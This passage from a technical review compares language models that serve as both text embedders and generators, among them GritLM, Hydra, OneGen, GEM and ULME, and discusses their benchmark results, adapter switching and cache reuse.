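The best causal version scores 1.2 points lower on embedding than the bidirectional one and generates equally well. Under the causal mask, the choice of pooling changes the score by more than that gap. The embedding-only models show a similar pattern, scoring 60.0 with causal attention, 61.0 when only the text part of the input is bidirectional, and 61.8 when the whole input is. Bidirectional attention helps, but a jointly trained model that always uses the causal mask still embeds text decently, which undercuts the claim that the two uses need different attention. The causal version still has modes in a weaker sense, because it uses separate input formats that differ by a few tokens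 in the prompt.

The type of attention also affects generation. A generation-only model trained with bidirectional attention over the prompt scored 50.7, compared with 55.2 for one trained with causal attention. The drop is unexpected because the whole prompt is available before the model starts to answer, so bidirectional attention over it should be harmless and might even help the model understand the request. Mistral was pretrained with causal attention, and a short fine-tuning run may not be enough to adapt it. Embedding mode starts from the same pretrained weights, though, and improves with bidirectional attention.

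Muennighoff and colleagues guess that one set of weights can handle both embedding and generation because a small number of parameters may act as a switch. These parameters would prepare the final states either for averaging or for the unembedding matrix, while the rest of the model processes the text the same way in both cases. They did not examine the model's internals to test this.

### Passing states from one mode to the other

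If the modes share most of their computation, a program should be able to reuse it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the natural place to try this. A RAG system embeds a question, finds a document with a similar embedding and puts both in a generator's prompt. GritLM uses the same network for embedding and generation, so a program could store the keys and values that attention computes for a text in embedding mode and pass them to the generator.

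The attention mask in embedding mode lets the model compute keys and values from the whole text, but the generator was never trained on keys and values computed this way. This mismatch is one form of the separation between embedding and generation that Liu and colleagues object to.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect using Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and an index of 2.7 million documents. They counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere.

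| Order in the prompt | Reused from embedding mode | Correct | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | nothing | 21.0% | none |
| Question, document | nothing | 30.5% | 43 GB |
| Question, document | question | 25.5% | 43 GB |
| Question, document | both | 21.6% | 30 TB |
| Document, question | nothing | 30.5% | 43 GB |
| Document, question | document | 33.4% | 30 TB |
| Document, question | both | 18.4% | 30 TB |

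Reusing the question lowers the score by 5 points. About 1 of those points comes from the input format, since ordinary RAG with the question in the embedding format scores 29.4%. The mask probably accounts for most of the other 4.

Reusing the document surprisingly raises the score by 3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model has to process a question exactly but needs only the gist of a document, so slightly corrupted states do no harm. That would explain an unchanged score better than a higher one. States computed from the whole document might also make the answer easier to find, although the poor result for bidirectional prompts is evidence against this.

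When GritLM reuses stored states for both the query and the document, accuracy falls to about the level of having no document. Neither text has attended to the other, and both were processed with the wrong attention mask for generation. GritLM's best-known practical promise, cutting four forward passes to two, depends on reusing both. The team expects that extra training on reused states would fix the problem, but did not test this.

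Reusing only one text saves time when that text is long. For a document of 4,000 tokens, the time to produce a short answer falls from 14.2 to 5.3 seconds on a CPU and from 0.39 to 0.27 seconds on a GPU. For a question of that length, it falls from 14.9 to 6.9 seconds on a CPU. At 250 tokens, reuse saves almost no time, and reusing a one-token question in front of a long document was slower on the CPU (18.3 seconds against 11.6). Storing keys and values for every document also takes about 700 times as much space as storing the embeddings and the text, or about 12.5 MB per document, though they can stay on disk until the document is needed.

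With a causal mask and a single input format, the keys and values stored for the question would be exactly those the generator needs, so reusing them would not reduce accuracy. GritLM gives this up for a score 1.2 points higher on MTEB.

### An adapter that switches off

GritLM's joint training changes the backbone, and the Mistral model it started from is gone. A LoRA adapter avoids this by keeping its change to each weight matrix $W$ separate, as the product of two thin matrices:

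$$W' = W + BA$$

If hidden states have 2,560 numbers, a square matrix $W$ has 6.6 million entries, while the adapter matrices $B$ and $A$ at rank 32 have 164,000 in total. To remove the adapter, the program stops adding $BA$.

*Hydra* (Georgiou, 2026) builds a two-mode model this way from Qwen3.5-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The embedding task is to find the page of a document that answers a question, using images of the pages, and the generation task is to answer questions about a page. A single adapter, trained only for retrieval, is on for embedding and off for generation. The adapter and a projection layer together have 66 million trained parameters, or 1.4% of the model.

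To embed a page, the program turns on the adapter, removes the causal mask in the 8 of 32 layers that have full attention, and projects the final states down to vectors of 320 numbers. To answer a question, it turns off the adapter, restores the mask, and applies the original unembedding matrix. Switching from embedding to generation and back takes 6.4 milliseconds, about 2% of the time it takes to generate one answer.

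Hydra doesn't pool its states into one vector. It keeps a separate vector for each position, compares every query vector $q_i$ with every page vector $d_j$ and adds up the best matches:

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

Hydra uses late interaction, which preserves more detail than the single embedding GritLM uses but takes more storage. Their retrieval scores therefore can't be compared.

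On 22 page-retrieval tasks, Hydra averages 0.7215 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top five results. A plain retriever trained with the same recipe on the same backbone averages 0.7210, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from -0.006 to 0.007. The tie is unsurprising because Hydra's training involves no generation. In embedding mode it is a plain retriever, so this is close to comparing two runs of the same recipe.

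Georgiou switched off the adapter for generation and compared the language model's 426 stored weight tensors with those of a freshly loaded Qwen3.5-4B. All 426 are byte-for-byte identical. They don't include the unembedding matrix, because Hydra's retrieval checkpoint doesn't store one. Qwen3.5 uses the same matrix to look up the starting vectors of tokens and to score next tokens, so Hydra scores next tokens with the lookup table, which training didn't change.

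Models with identical weights can still generate different text. On DocVQA, a set of questions about document images, only 71% of Hydra's answers match the base model's exactly, because Georgiou wrote a custom generation loop that differs from the standard one in details such as which tokens end an answer. Answer quality is almost the same (0.549 against 0.545 on a measure of string similarity). In a second version of Hydra, built on a different backbone, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, all 2,801 test answers match the base model's exactly.

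The practical benefit is lower memory use. Georgiou reports that memory peaks at 28.85 GB with a separate retriever and generator loaded side by side, and at 10.77 GB with Hydra, a reduction of 63%. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit. Georgiou measured peaks of 9.57 GB for Hydra's retrieval mode and 9.46 GB for the plain generator, about 19 GB in total, so the two-model baseline seems to include more than two models' worth of memory. Compared with 19 GB, the reduction would be 43%.

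### Ways the switch can fail

As Georgiou acknowledges, turning an adapter on and off had been done before. An earlier product-search system, ColQwen2_4RAG, did it with an older Qwen model. Georgiou mainly contributes an account of what can go wrong, including two failures that produce no error message.

The bidirectional mask is a setting of the running program, not a stored weight, so removing the adapter doesn't remove it. If the program doesn't restore the causal mask, tokens in the prompt attend to later ones and generation breaks, even though every weight is correct. Hydra keeps both versions of the attention function for each affected layer and swaps them along with the adapter.

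The other failure involves the unembedding matrix, which retrieval training can alter even when it isn't part of the adapter. If the matrix doubles as the lookup table, gradients can reach it through the table. If nobody explicitly froze the matrix, multi-GPU training software may also gather gradients for it, and rounding errors then accumulate over thousands of steps. In either case the generator gets worse while the retriever still works well, so the damage can go unnoticed.

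Georgiou also tested whether GritLM's joint training would work better, by training a second adapter, at rank 16, on a mixture of 80% retrieval batches and 20% generation batches. It scored 0.8893 on nine retrieval tasks, against 0.8842 for a retrieval-only adapter of the same rank. Georgiou considers the difference no more than noise, though the joint adapter was trained with much smaller batches. With the adapter off, generation is by definition the same for both.

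Joint training should have added the ability to generate with the adapter on, but this failed completely. On 200 questions about document images, the model gave the token "The" a probability of 0.91, whatever the image showed. Georgiou concludes that a low-rank update lacks the capacity for both attention modes, given that GritLM managed it by training all the weights. That could be right, but the test covers only one run, with one rank and one data mixture. A larger share of generation batches might have fixed the problem without a higher rank. For now, the result supports a narrow version of the separate-modes view, that this small adapter could not serve both uses and the program had to switch it off to generate text.

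SV-RAG, an earlier system for long documents, uses one adapter to find the relevant pages and another to answer the question, swapping them on the same frozen backbone. The adapters add about 2% to the parameters. The benefit of the answering adapter depends on the questions. With Phi-3-vision as the backbone, it raised exact-match accuracy from 13% to 58% on the slide collection that supplied its training data, but lowered accuracy from 30.7% to 28.4% on a different set of long documents. Much of the improvement may come from answering in the expected format. Hydra gives up that kind of gain to keep its generator unchanged.

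Both systems save memory but not computation. The adapter changes the keys and values, so after embedding a page, Hydra must process it again to answer questions about it. Activated LoRA, a variant that can reuse stored keys and values across stages of a RAG system, is meant to avoid this repeated processing. A single copy of the model also can't embed for one user while generating for another, which two separate models can do. Georgiou tested retrieval and answering separately and never ran the full pipeline, so it is unknown how well Hydra answers from the pages it retrieves.

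### Why exact recovery is not a shared representation

Hydra's 426 identical tensors show only that the original weights were still in memory, not that embedding and generation are nearly the same computation. If $W' = W + BA$ and the program stops adding $BA$, it recovers $W$ whatever the value of $BA$. Even an adapter that filled Qwen's hidden states with noise would leave the generator intact once the program stopped applying it.

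The adapter's small size is slightly better evidence. Hydra trains 1.4% as many parameters as the model has in total, so it must get most of its ability to read a page from the frozen weights. But the adapter acts in every layer of the language model, and small changes to each layer can add up to a large change in the final state. Generation fails with the adapter on, which suggests that the change is large, at least for the jointly trained adapter.

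GritLM is a stronger case because the same 7 billion parameters produce both the embeddings and the text, with no separate part to switch off. Even so, a network of that size could hold two fairly separate sets of components, with the attention mask and the marker in the input determining which set is used. Matching scores on MTEB and on generation tests can't rule this out.

The caching experiment comes closer to testing this view, although Muennighoff and colleagues designed it to save time. When GritLM answers from a stored document, its generation mode reads keys and values that its embedding mode produced. It answers 33.4% of the questions correctly this way, compared with 21.0% without a document. Generation training never included such keys and values, so the two modes must represent the facts in a document in a largely compatible way. The 5-point drop for stored questions shows that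 the compatibility is only partial, and these results don't show whether both modes use the same attention heads.

### The case for two separate models

Even if one model can do both jobs at full quality, it may not be the sensible choice. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that GritLM 7B takes far more compute to run than most embedding models. BGE Large, an embedder with 335 million parameters, scores 64.2 on the original MTEB, against GritLM's 66.8. GritLM uses about 20 times as many parameters to gain those 2.6 points. The extra compute hardly matters for a single question, but it adds up when a search system has to embed every document in its collection.

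Another objection to a unified model is that its vectors can be long. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that vector length determines how much storage and memory a large index needs. GritLM's embeddings have 4,096 numbers and BGE Large's have 1,024, so GritLM's take four times the space, or 44 GB rather than 11 GB for the 2.7 million documents in the caching experiment. This objection is easier to answer than the one about computation, because a unified model can produce shorter vectors. In an early test, adding a layer that reduced GritLM's embeddings to 1,024 numbers lowered its MTEB average from 62.7 to 62.1.

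Small embedders have improved a lot since then. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) has 677 million parameters and scores 71.7 on MTEB(eng, v2), about 10 points more than LLM2Vec-Gen with Qwen3-8B and 6 more than the supervised LLM2Vec. The comparison is useful to someone who just wants good embeddings, but it isn't a fair test of the designs, because Jina AI trained its model to imitate a larger embedder that had itself been heavily trained for retrieval.

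The memory argument for unification also weakens when the embedder is small. Hydra's savings are measured against two models of 4 billion parameters each. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google embedder that needs 271 million parameters for text, or 439 million for text and images. At 16 bits per weight, the larger configuration takes about 0.9 GB. Hydra's peak memory is 1.3 GB above that of the plain generator, so adding a small separate embedder could take no more memory than adding Hydra's retrieval mode, though it might not find pages as well as Hydra's late interaction does.

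Separate models are also easier to maintain. A company that replaces its generator can keep its old embedder and its old index. If one set of weights does both jobs, the company has to re-embed every stored document when it changes the weights.

Muennighoff and colleagues reply that GritLM with caching should still be faster than a pipeline with a small embedder when texts are long, because the generator in such a pipeline has to process the retrieved document from scratch. This is a fair point, but it depends on either storing 30 TB of keys and values, or reusing only those of the question and losing 5 points of accuracy.

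### How current embedding models are built

The leading developers have mostly settled on a compromise: they turn a generator into an embedder without trying to preserve its ability to generate. EmbeddingGemma 2 is a well-documented example. Schechter Vera and colleagues take a pretrained Gemma 4 generator, replace the causal mask with a bidirectional one, average the final states and add a new projection layer. This setup matches GritLM's embedding mode except in the details, but the training includes no next-token loss. The model mostly learns to imitate a larger embedder's vectors early in training, which later shifts to the contrastive loss.

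The result needs little storage as well as little compute. EmbeddingGemma 2 produces 768 numbers per text, and its training applies the losses to the first 128, 256 and 512 numbers as well as to the full vector, so users can keep only those first numbers. At 128 numbers each, the embeddings of the 2.7 million documents would fit into 1.4 GB.

The larger embedder that it imitates has a similar origin. According to *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), Google initialized that model from Gemini and fine-tuned it on embedding tasks, with Gemini's training counted as the embedder's pretraining. Jina AI's model also starts from an existing language model, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B.

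This practice partly supports both sides. Developers' choice to start from a model pretrained for generation suggests that this pretraining produces most of what an embedder needs, but they clearly don't think that a few added tokens are enough. EmbeddingGemma 2's training covered about 2.9 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, including 300 billion in the text-only stage. GritLM's took 1,253 steps, or about 2.6 million text pairs. GritLM's fine-tuning needed little compute compared with pretraining, but that isn't obviously true of the embedders that a unified model now has to beat. Matching them could mean adding a next-token loss to a training run as large as EmbeddingGemma 2's.

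Using one model makes the most sense on phones and other small devices. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) uses generators of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. A 271-million-parameter embedder would be twice the size of the smaller one. The paper's model shares more than GritLM or Hydra. It turns each document into 16 or 32 vectors and stores them once. It uses these vectors to find the document and, after a small learned transformation, in place of the document's text when it generates an answer. On average, it matches an ordinary RAG system that uses ten times as much context.

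Killingback and colleagues warn against training vectors for either search or generation and then adapting them to the other task, because the model can forget the first task. Freezing the vectors prevents this but leaves them badly suited to the second task. Training on both tasks from the start worked best, but the team still had to scale the retrieval targets so that what search requires of the vectors did not displace what the generator has to read from them.

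## The view that one causal pass can yield both

After embedding a text, GritLM has to process it again to answer it, unless some loss of accuracy is acceptable, and Hydra always has to. A third group of researchers avoids this second pass by using the same attention mask and weights for both tasks. The model reads one sequence from left to right, and some positions produce the embedding while others produce text.

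### The collision argument

A chat model might begin its answers to "How do I renew a passport?" and "How do I bake bread?" with "To", and its answer to "What is the process for getting a new passport?" with "The". The next-token loss then favours similar final states for the first two questions, while a contrastive loss favours them for the two passport questions. If a question's final state has to satisfy both losses, they pull it in different directions, which Liu and colleagues call a representational collision.

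In *OneGen*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a system around an earlier form of the argument. They distinguish three roles a token can have: predicting the next token, providing context for other tokens, and representing a text for retrieval. In their design, no token both predicts the next token and represents a text for retrieval.

The argument establishes a tension between the two uses, but not how much it harms performance. A state with 4,096 numbers can represent the first word of the answer in some directions and the subject of the question in others, and in the toy example a change of scale was enough for one state to serve both uses. The developer can also resolve the tension with little extra compute by adding a token after the question and reading the embedding there, which leaves the question's own states unchanged for the generator.

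### Retrieval tokens inside an answer

OneGen learns to generate a special retrieval token when a retrieval is required. Asked whether Alan Turing and Newton came from the same country, it first generates "What is Alan Turing's country?" and then the retrieval token. The final hidden state at that token is the query embedding. The program inserts the stored document with the most similar embedding into the sequence. The model then generates "England" and repeats the process for Newton.

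Training applies a contrastive loss at the retrieval tokens and the next-token loss to the rest of what the model writes, so no retrieval token is trained to predict what follows it. That is fine when a retrieved document follows, but in some tasks the model must continue writing immediately. In entity linking, for example, the model copies a passage and matches each name in it to a Wikipedia page. Zhang and colleagues therefore put a "continue" token after the retrieval token, and the model predicts the next word from there.

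OneGen was tested on questions that take several lookups. The baseline was the same generator, fine-tuned on the same texts without the retrieval loss and paired with Contriever, an older and much smaller retriever. With Llama-2-7B, OneGen raised F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 65.6 to 67.9 on HotpotQA and from 74.4 to 78.9 on 2WIKI. It also ranked the right document first more often, by 2.1 points on HotpotQA and 1.0 on 2WIKI. Better retrieval probably doesn't explain the whole F1 gain on 2WIKI, so the retrieval loss may have helped the generator a little.

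In entity linking, the step where the model only marks names needs no retrieval, so it is a cleaner test of generation. OneGen scores 71.5 on this step, and an ordinary fine-tune of the same model scores 71.1. The evidence on retrieval is weaker because the main comparisons are with other systems, not with a copy of the model trained only to retrieve.

The time saved is modest. In simulated conversations with five lookups, skipping the second pass over the query made OneGen 4% to 20% faster, depending on the query's length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the model does both jobs without interference.

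### Generating before embedding

OneGen's retrieval token comes after text the model has written, so the token's embedding can draw on that text. Two later systems generate text specifically to improve the embedding.

GIRCSE, from Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages*, generates vectors instead of words. At each step the model computes its usual probabilities $p_i$ for the next token. An ordinary generator would pick one token, but GIRCSE averages the starting vectors $v_i$ of all tokens, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the result back in as the next input:

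$$x_{\text{next}} = \sum_i p_i \, v_i$$

After five steps, the embedding is the average of the final states at the generated positions. The generated tokens depend on the text, unlike LLM2Vec-Gen's added tokens, which are the same for every text. Because averaging is smooth, the contrastive loss can also train the generation steps, which it couldn't do if each step picked a single word. Training applies the contrastive loss after every step and adds a penalty if a later step does worse than an earlier one.

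With Mistral 7B and 50,000 training examples, an ordinary contrastive embedder that reads the last state scores 63.8 on MTEB(eng, v2). Generating vectors first raises the score to 65.2, adding the loss at every step raises it to 65.7, and adding the penalty raises it to 66.3. The model was trained with five vectors but keeps improving with up to 20 at test time. An ordinary embedder made to generate extra tokens often gets worse, so the extra steps help only if the model has been trained to use them.

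GIRCSE is trained without a next-token loss, so it isn't a unified model. It is still useful evidence because its gain can't come from keeping the ability to generate text. The embedding benefits from extra steps of computation, and each step uses the unembedding matrix.

### GEM, which reasons in words

Shen and Macdonald's GEM, published in August 2026, does its extra computation in ordinary text. Given a query, the model writes a short analysis of what the user wants and what would make a document relevant. The program then appends one embedding token and reads the final state at that token as the embedding. Because the token comes after the end of the response, the model never has to predict a next token from it. For documents, the program appends the embedding token without having the model write an analysis first.

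Training such a model requires unusual data, because a document that answers a query may not fit a particular analysis of that query. Shen and Macdonald had the backbone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, write eight analyses per query. They discarded those under which the known relevant document no longer counted as relevant. For most of the remaining queries, another model wrote a document that fitted the chosen analysis and another on the same topic that didn't. Without these synthetic documents, GEM's score on BRIGHT, the benchmark of queries that require reasoning, drops from 29.1 to 25.8.

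Several variants help to locate the source of GEM's improvement on BRIGHT:

| Set-up | BRIGHT |
|---|---|
| Embedding only, ordinary training data | 21.4 |
| Embedding only, trained on GEM's data | 24.5 |
| Embedding only, ordinary data, with reasoning from the plain backbone added to the query | 27.3 |
| GEM, writing no reasoning at test time | 21.0 |
| GEM | 29.1 |
| GEM's reasoning, embedded by a model trained without the generation loss | 30.0 |

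GEM scores 29.1 against 21.4 in the headline comparison, but the 21.4 model had different training data. GEM's lead over the model trained on the same data is 4.6 points. This advantage also depends on GEM writing out its reasoning. Without that step, its score falls to 21.0.

To test whether GEM's reasoning helps simply by adding useful words to the query, Shen and Macdonald gave it to four other retrievers. They used FollowIR, a benchmark that measures whether a retriever changes its ranking correctly when the user's instructions change, on a scale from -100 to 100. GEM scores 11.7. Adding its reasoning lowered the scores of three of the four retrievers (Promptriever, the best of them, fell from 11.2 to 9.6) and raised the fourth only from -3.1 to -2.3. Instructions often include what *not* to retrieve, and a retriever that matches words may rank those documents higher.

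This is good evidence that GEM's embedding token has learned to use the reasoning, at least for instructions. It doesn't settle the question for BRIGHT, where extra words clearly help. BM25, which only matches keywords, rises from 14.8 to 26.5 when GPT-4's reasoning is added to the queries. The third row of the table is more relevant still, because it shows that an embedder that never trained on reasoning gets 5.9 of GEM's 7.7-point improvement from text written by the same backbone. However, that text was much longer than GEM's. GEM reaches the same 27.3 when told to write only about 64 words, and takes about a twentieth of the time.

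Reusing the stored keys and values saves little of the total time. With reuse, GEM takes about 25 milliseconds to embed after generation, however long the reasoning is. Processing everything again takes 72 milliseconds for the longest responses and no longer than reuse for the shortest. Even the 64-word version needs 2.85 seconds per query, nearly all of it spent generating text. The main practical benefit is having one model in memory instead of two.

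### An earlier model with the same name

Caojin Zhang, Qiang Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GEM: Empowering LLM for Both Embedding Generation and Language Understanding*, describe an unrelated system from Meta that doesn't reason before embedding. Training inserts special tokens into a fifth of the texts and changes the mask so that the words after them can't attend to the words before them. In one task, the model has to repeat the earlier text after the special tokens. All the information must pass through those tokens, so they learn to summarize it. A contrastive loss then pulls together the embeddings of a text and a copy with some words missing. The method needs no labelled pairs and can work with as few as 32,000 training texts, but it slightly lowers the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

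Liu and colleagues group the Meta model with GritLM, as one whose generation and embedding losses never supervise each other. That description doesn't seem to fit the Meta model. Its next-token loss trains the embedding tokens quite directly, because the later text can draw on the earlier text only through those tokens. In Liu and colleagues' system, the answer can attend to the question as well as to the added tokens, so the model could in principle ignore the added tokens when it writes.

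### ULME: four slots and three losses

ULME (October 2026) is the fullest statement of this view. Its input is the question, then four trained tokens called slots, then the answer, all under an ordinary causal mask. Slot 0 provides the "semantic embedding", which most of the benchmarks use, and slot 3 provides a "reasoning embedding". A document has one slot, at its end.

Three losses train the model together.

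- The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}$ pulls slot 0 of a query towards the slot of its matching document and away from other documents. It also runs in the other direction, from documents to queries.
- The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual next-token loss on the answer.
- The predictive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ trains slot 3 to pick out the question's own answer from the other answers in the batch.

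For the predictive loss, write $s$ for the state at slot 3, $r$ for the average of the answer's hidden states and $r_k$ for the same average for each answer in the batch. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s \cdot \text{sg}(r)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s \cdot \text{sg}(r_k)/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

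The stop-gradient, sg, leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing weight updates. Without it, training could reduce the loss by moving either the slot towards the answer or the answer towards the slot. Liu and colleagues want only the first. The answer's states are computed from both the question and the answer, so they contain more information than the slot and should serve as the target. Moving them towards the slot could also make them less useful for predicting tokens, which is their main purpose. The stop-gradient protects them only partially, because the slot and the answer share all their weights, so any update made for the slot also changes the answer's states a little. Liu and colleagues keep the stop-gradient in all their ablation tables, so the results don't show how much it matters.

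Like LLM2Vec-Gen, ULME trains added tokens to represent the likely answer, but it changes the backbone and takes its target from the model's own states instead of a separate teacher.

Two details limit how far the losses can supervise one another in a single pass. First, they use different training data. The contrastive loss uses E5, a collection of labelled search pairs, while the other two use OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems with worked solutions. No example serves all three losses, because the search queries have no answers to predict and the reasoning problems have no documents to match. Second, slot 0 comes before slot 3 and can't attend to it, so the predictive loss can improve the embedding at slot 0 only by changing the shared weights.

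### What the slots contribute

Liu and colleagues varied the number of slots with Qwen2.5-7B. They tested embeddings on ten MTEB tasks, and generation on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With no slots, the embedding is the last hidden state of the question.

| Slots | Embedding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 74.5 | 87.8 |
| 1 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 89.4 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 76.4 | 89.8 |
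| 4 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| 8 | 63.6 | 76.3 | 89.9 |

They attribute the 5.2-point difference between no slots and four to the collision. But a single slot recovers 3.8 of those points, and it doesn't obviously remove the collision. The last slot comes just before the answer, so with one slot, the same state has to provide both embeddings and also predict the answer's first word. Leaving that prediction out of the loss would avoid the problem, but then nothing would train the model to start its answers. Slot 0 is free of the other jobs only when there is a second slot, which adds just 0.7 points.

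Most of the benefit seems to come from having a dedicated token at all. That makes sense, because a question can end in a question mark, a name or a line break, while the dedicated token is the same for every text and signals that a summary is due. It also fits Springer and colleagues' test with a random final token. Adding a token is still good advice, but the collision itself may do fairly little harm.

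The generation columns call for more caution because Liu and colleagues' full results list the same four-slot Qwen2.5-7B model at 74.25 on MMLU, not 76.5. That 2.25-point discrepancy is larger than the 2-point effect they attribute to the slots.

ULME's slots also differ less than their names suggest. Slot 0 averages only 0.65 points higher than slot 3 across the 41 tasks of MTEB(eng, v2). Slot 0's largest lead is 4.8 points, on finding duplicate questions, and slot 3's is 3.6 points, on finding evidence about climate claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that slot 0 captures shared words and slot 3 captures reasoning, but some tasks fit this account poorly. For example, slot 0 scores 2.6 points higher on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

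### What the losses contribute

They then removed one loss at a time:

| Losses used | Embedding | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and predictive | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |
| Contrastive and predictive | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive and generation | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |
| All three | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

Even single runs support some conclusions. Without the contrastive loss, slot 0 is nearly useless as an embedding, so learning to answer does not by itself give the model a good embedding geometry. Without the generation loss, the model loses much of its ability to answer, as GritLM's embedding-only control did. Adding the contrastive loss to the other two barely changes the generation scores (from 76.6 to 76.5, and from 90.1 to 90.0).

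Liu and colleagues also claim that the two uses reinforce each other. They point out that removing the generation loss lowers the embedding score by 2.8 points, even though the contrastive loss remains. But the predictive loss also remains, and its target is the average of the answer's states. If the model is getting worse at generating text, those states are probably getting worse too, and the slots are being trained on worse targets. The drop may therefore show that the predictive loss depends on the model generating well, not that learning to generate improves embeddings in general.

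The table doesn't show whether generation training helps, because it has no row for the contrastive loss alone. If that row scored 61, adding the generation loss would lower the score to 60.2, and adding the predictive loss would have no effect unless the generation loss were added too. If it scored 58, each loss would help on its own.

The predictive loss has the best-supported effect. Adding it to the other two losses raises the embedding score from 60.2 to 63.8. The reason is less clear, because the loss is itself contrastive and gives the model many extra question-answer pairs to match. A control that encoded the same answers as ordinary documents would show whether the gain depends on hidden states from the generator's own pass or only on having more pairs.

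The choice of target matters too. Averaging over all the answer's states gives 63.8, a length-weighted average gives 62.7, and the last state gives 61.9. Liu and colleagues see another conflict here, because each state is used to predict the next token and averaging cancels out the effect of that prediction. Truncation may also contribute, since training cuts answers to 512 tokens and the last state of a long solution could come from the middle of a calculation.

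### Comparisons with other models

On the full MTEB(eng, v2), ULME with Qwen3-8B scores 66.0, which is 4.1 points above LLM2Vec-Gen and 9.2 above LLM2Vec. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to their training objective because the backbone is the same. But they took the baseline scores from BehnamGhader and colleagues, who had trained those models without labelled pairs. ULME was trained on labelled pairs, and it scores only 0.3 points above the supervised version of LLM2Vec.

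The same problem affects GIRCSE, which ULME's table lists with a score of 56.5. That score is for a version that BehnamGhader and colleagues retrained without labelled data and marked as self-supervised, a label that ULME's table omits. The original supervised GIRCSE scores 67.8 with Mistral 7B. Tsai and colleagues also trained a plain causal embedder on 200,000 labelled examples. It scores 64.2 with Qwen2.5-7B, while ULME scores 63.3 with the instruction-tuned version of that backbone. The training data differ, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra losses do harm, but it gives no reason to think that ULME embeds better than a model trained with only a contrastive loss.

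The claim that embedding training improves generation has a similar weakness. On GSM8K, ULME with Qwen3-8B scores 89.5, while the same backbone trained only on the generation data scores 78.6. However, the original backbone scores 91.2, so ULME reduced performance less than the control did but didn't improve on the original. The control also trained on one example per GPU at each step, while ULME trained on eight. Over 3,000 steps on eight GPUs, the control saw 24,000 examples and ULME saw 192,000. The smaller batches would make training noisier, which might explain the control's lower score even if the embedding losses had no effect. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the control beats ULME by 4.2 points.

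ULME also improves only slightly on the backbone at writing code. With Qwen3-8B as the backbone, ULME scores 72.6 on HumanEval and the backbone alone scores 71.3, a difference of two problems out of 164. Liu and colleagues report that performance on multi-turn chat and strict output formats such as JSON got somewhat worse, and they blame the narrow generation data.

ULME still shows that embedding and generation can coexist in one model. With one set of weights, one causal mask and a few added tokens, it embeds about as well as a supervised LLM2Vec and keeps most of its backbone's scores on standard tests, without GritLM's change of mask or Hydra's removable adapter. But Liu and colleagues test retrieval and generation separately, so they don't show how well the model answers after retrieving a document with its own slots. Of the systems in this section, only OneGen has been tested this way.

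### Does learning to generate improve embeddings?

The question has two versions that are easy to confuse. One is whether adding a next-token loss during training improves the embeddings, and the other is whether generating something before embedding improves them.

There is little evidence that joint training with a generation loss improves embeddings. GritLM's joint model tied with its embedding-only control once both had good data, and Georgiou considered the small gain from joint training in Hydra to be noise. Shen and Macdonald's comparison is the most direct, because both models embed exactly the same reasoning. The model trained without the generation loss scores higher, at 30.0 against 29.1 on BRIGHT and 12.5 against 11.7 on FollowIR, but it can no longer write the reasoning itself and produces repetitive text when asked to. GEM's BRIGHT score stays between 28.9 and 29.3 as the weight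 on the generation loss rises from 0.01 to 0.3, and falls to 27.3 at a weight of 1.

The generation loss therefore looks like a small tradeoff for keeping the model's ability to generate text. GEM scores higher than its backbone on GSM8K (82.1 against 76.9) and MMLU (65.1 against 61.8), but about 2 points lower on following instructions and writing code.

The second version has much better support. GIRCSE gains from generating vectors, and GEM gains 8.1 points on BRIGHT by writing out its reasoning. ULME uses its slots to try to get the same kind of benefit without generating anything, by training the model to anticipate its answer. So far the slots provide little of that benefit. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ULME scores 19.6 on BRIGHT, close to the 21.0 that GEM scores when it embeds the query without reasoning first.

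## How few parameters the switch needs

Muennighoff and colleagues guessed that a small number of parameters switches GritLM between embedding and generation. But GritLM's training changed all 7 billion weights, so it can't show how small that number is. A more direct test is to freeze a generator, train as few parameters as possible with a contrastive loss, and compare the result with an embedder whose weights were all trained.

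### Tuning only the bias terms

*SGPT* (Muennighoff, 2022) ran this test two years before GritLM. Many linear layers in older transformers multiply their input $x$ by a matrix $W$ and add a bias vector $b$, giving $Wx + b$. SGPT freezes the matrices and trains only the biases. At width 4,096, a square matrix has 16.8 million entries and its bias has 4,096, so the biases make up less than 0.1% of the model.

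The generators were GPT-Neo, in three sizes, and GPT-J, which has 5.8 billion parameters without its unembedding matrix. Muennighoff pooled their states with a weighted mean and trained them on pairs of related sentences, or on MS MARCO for search. The scores below are averages on USEB, which tests how well a model finds related texts, such as duplicate questions and paraphrased tweets. They include BERT, a bidirectional model, for comparison.

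| Model | Biases trained | Share of model | Full fine-tuning | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109M | 103,000 | 0.094% | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 74,000 | 0.060% | 51.1 | 50.6 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 395,000 | 0.030% | 54.2 | 53.1 |

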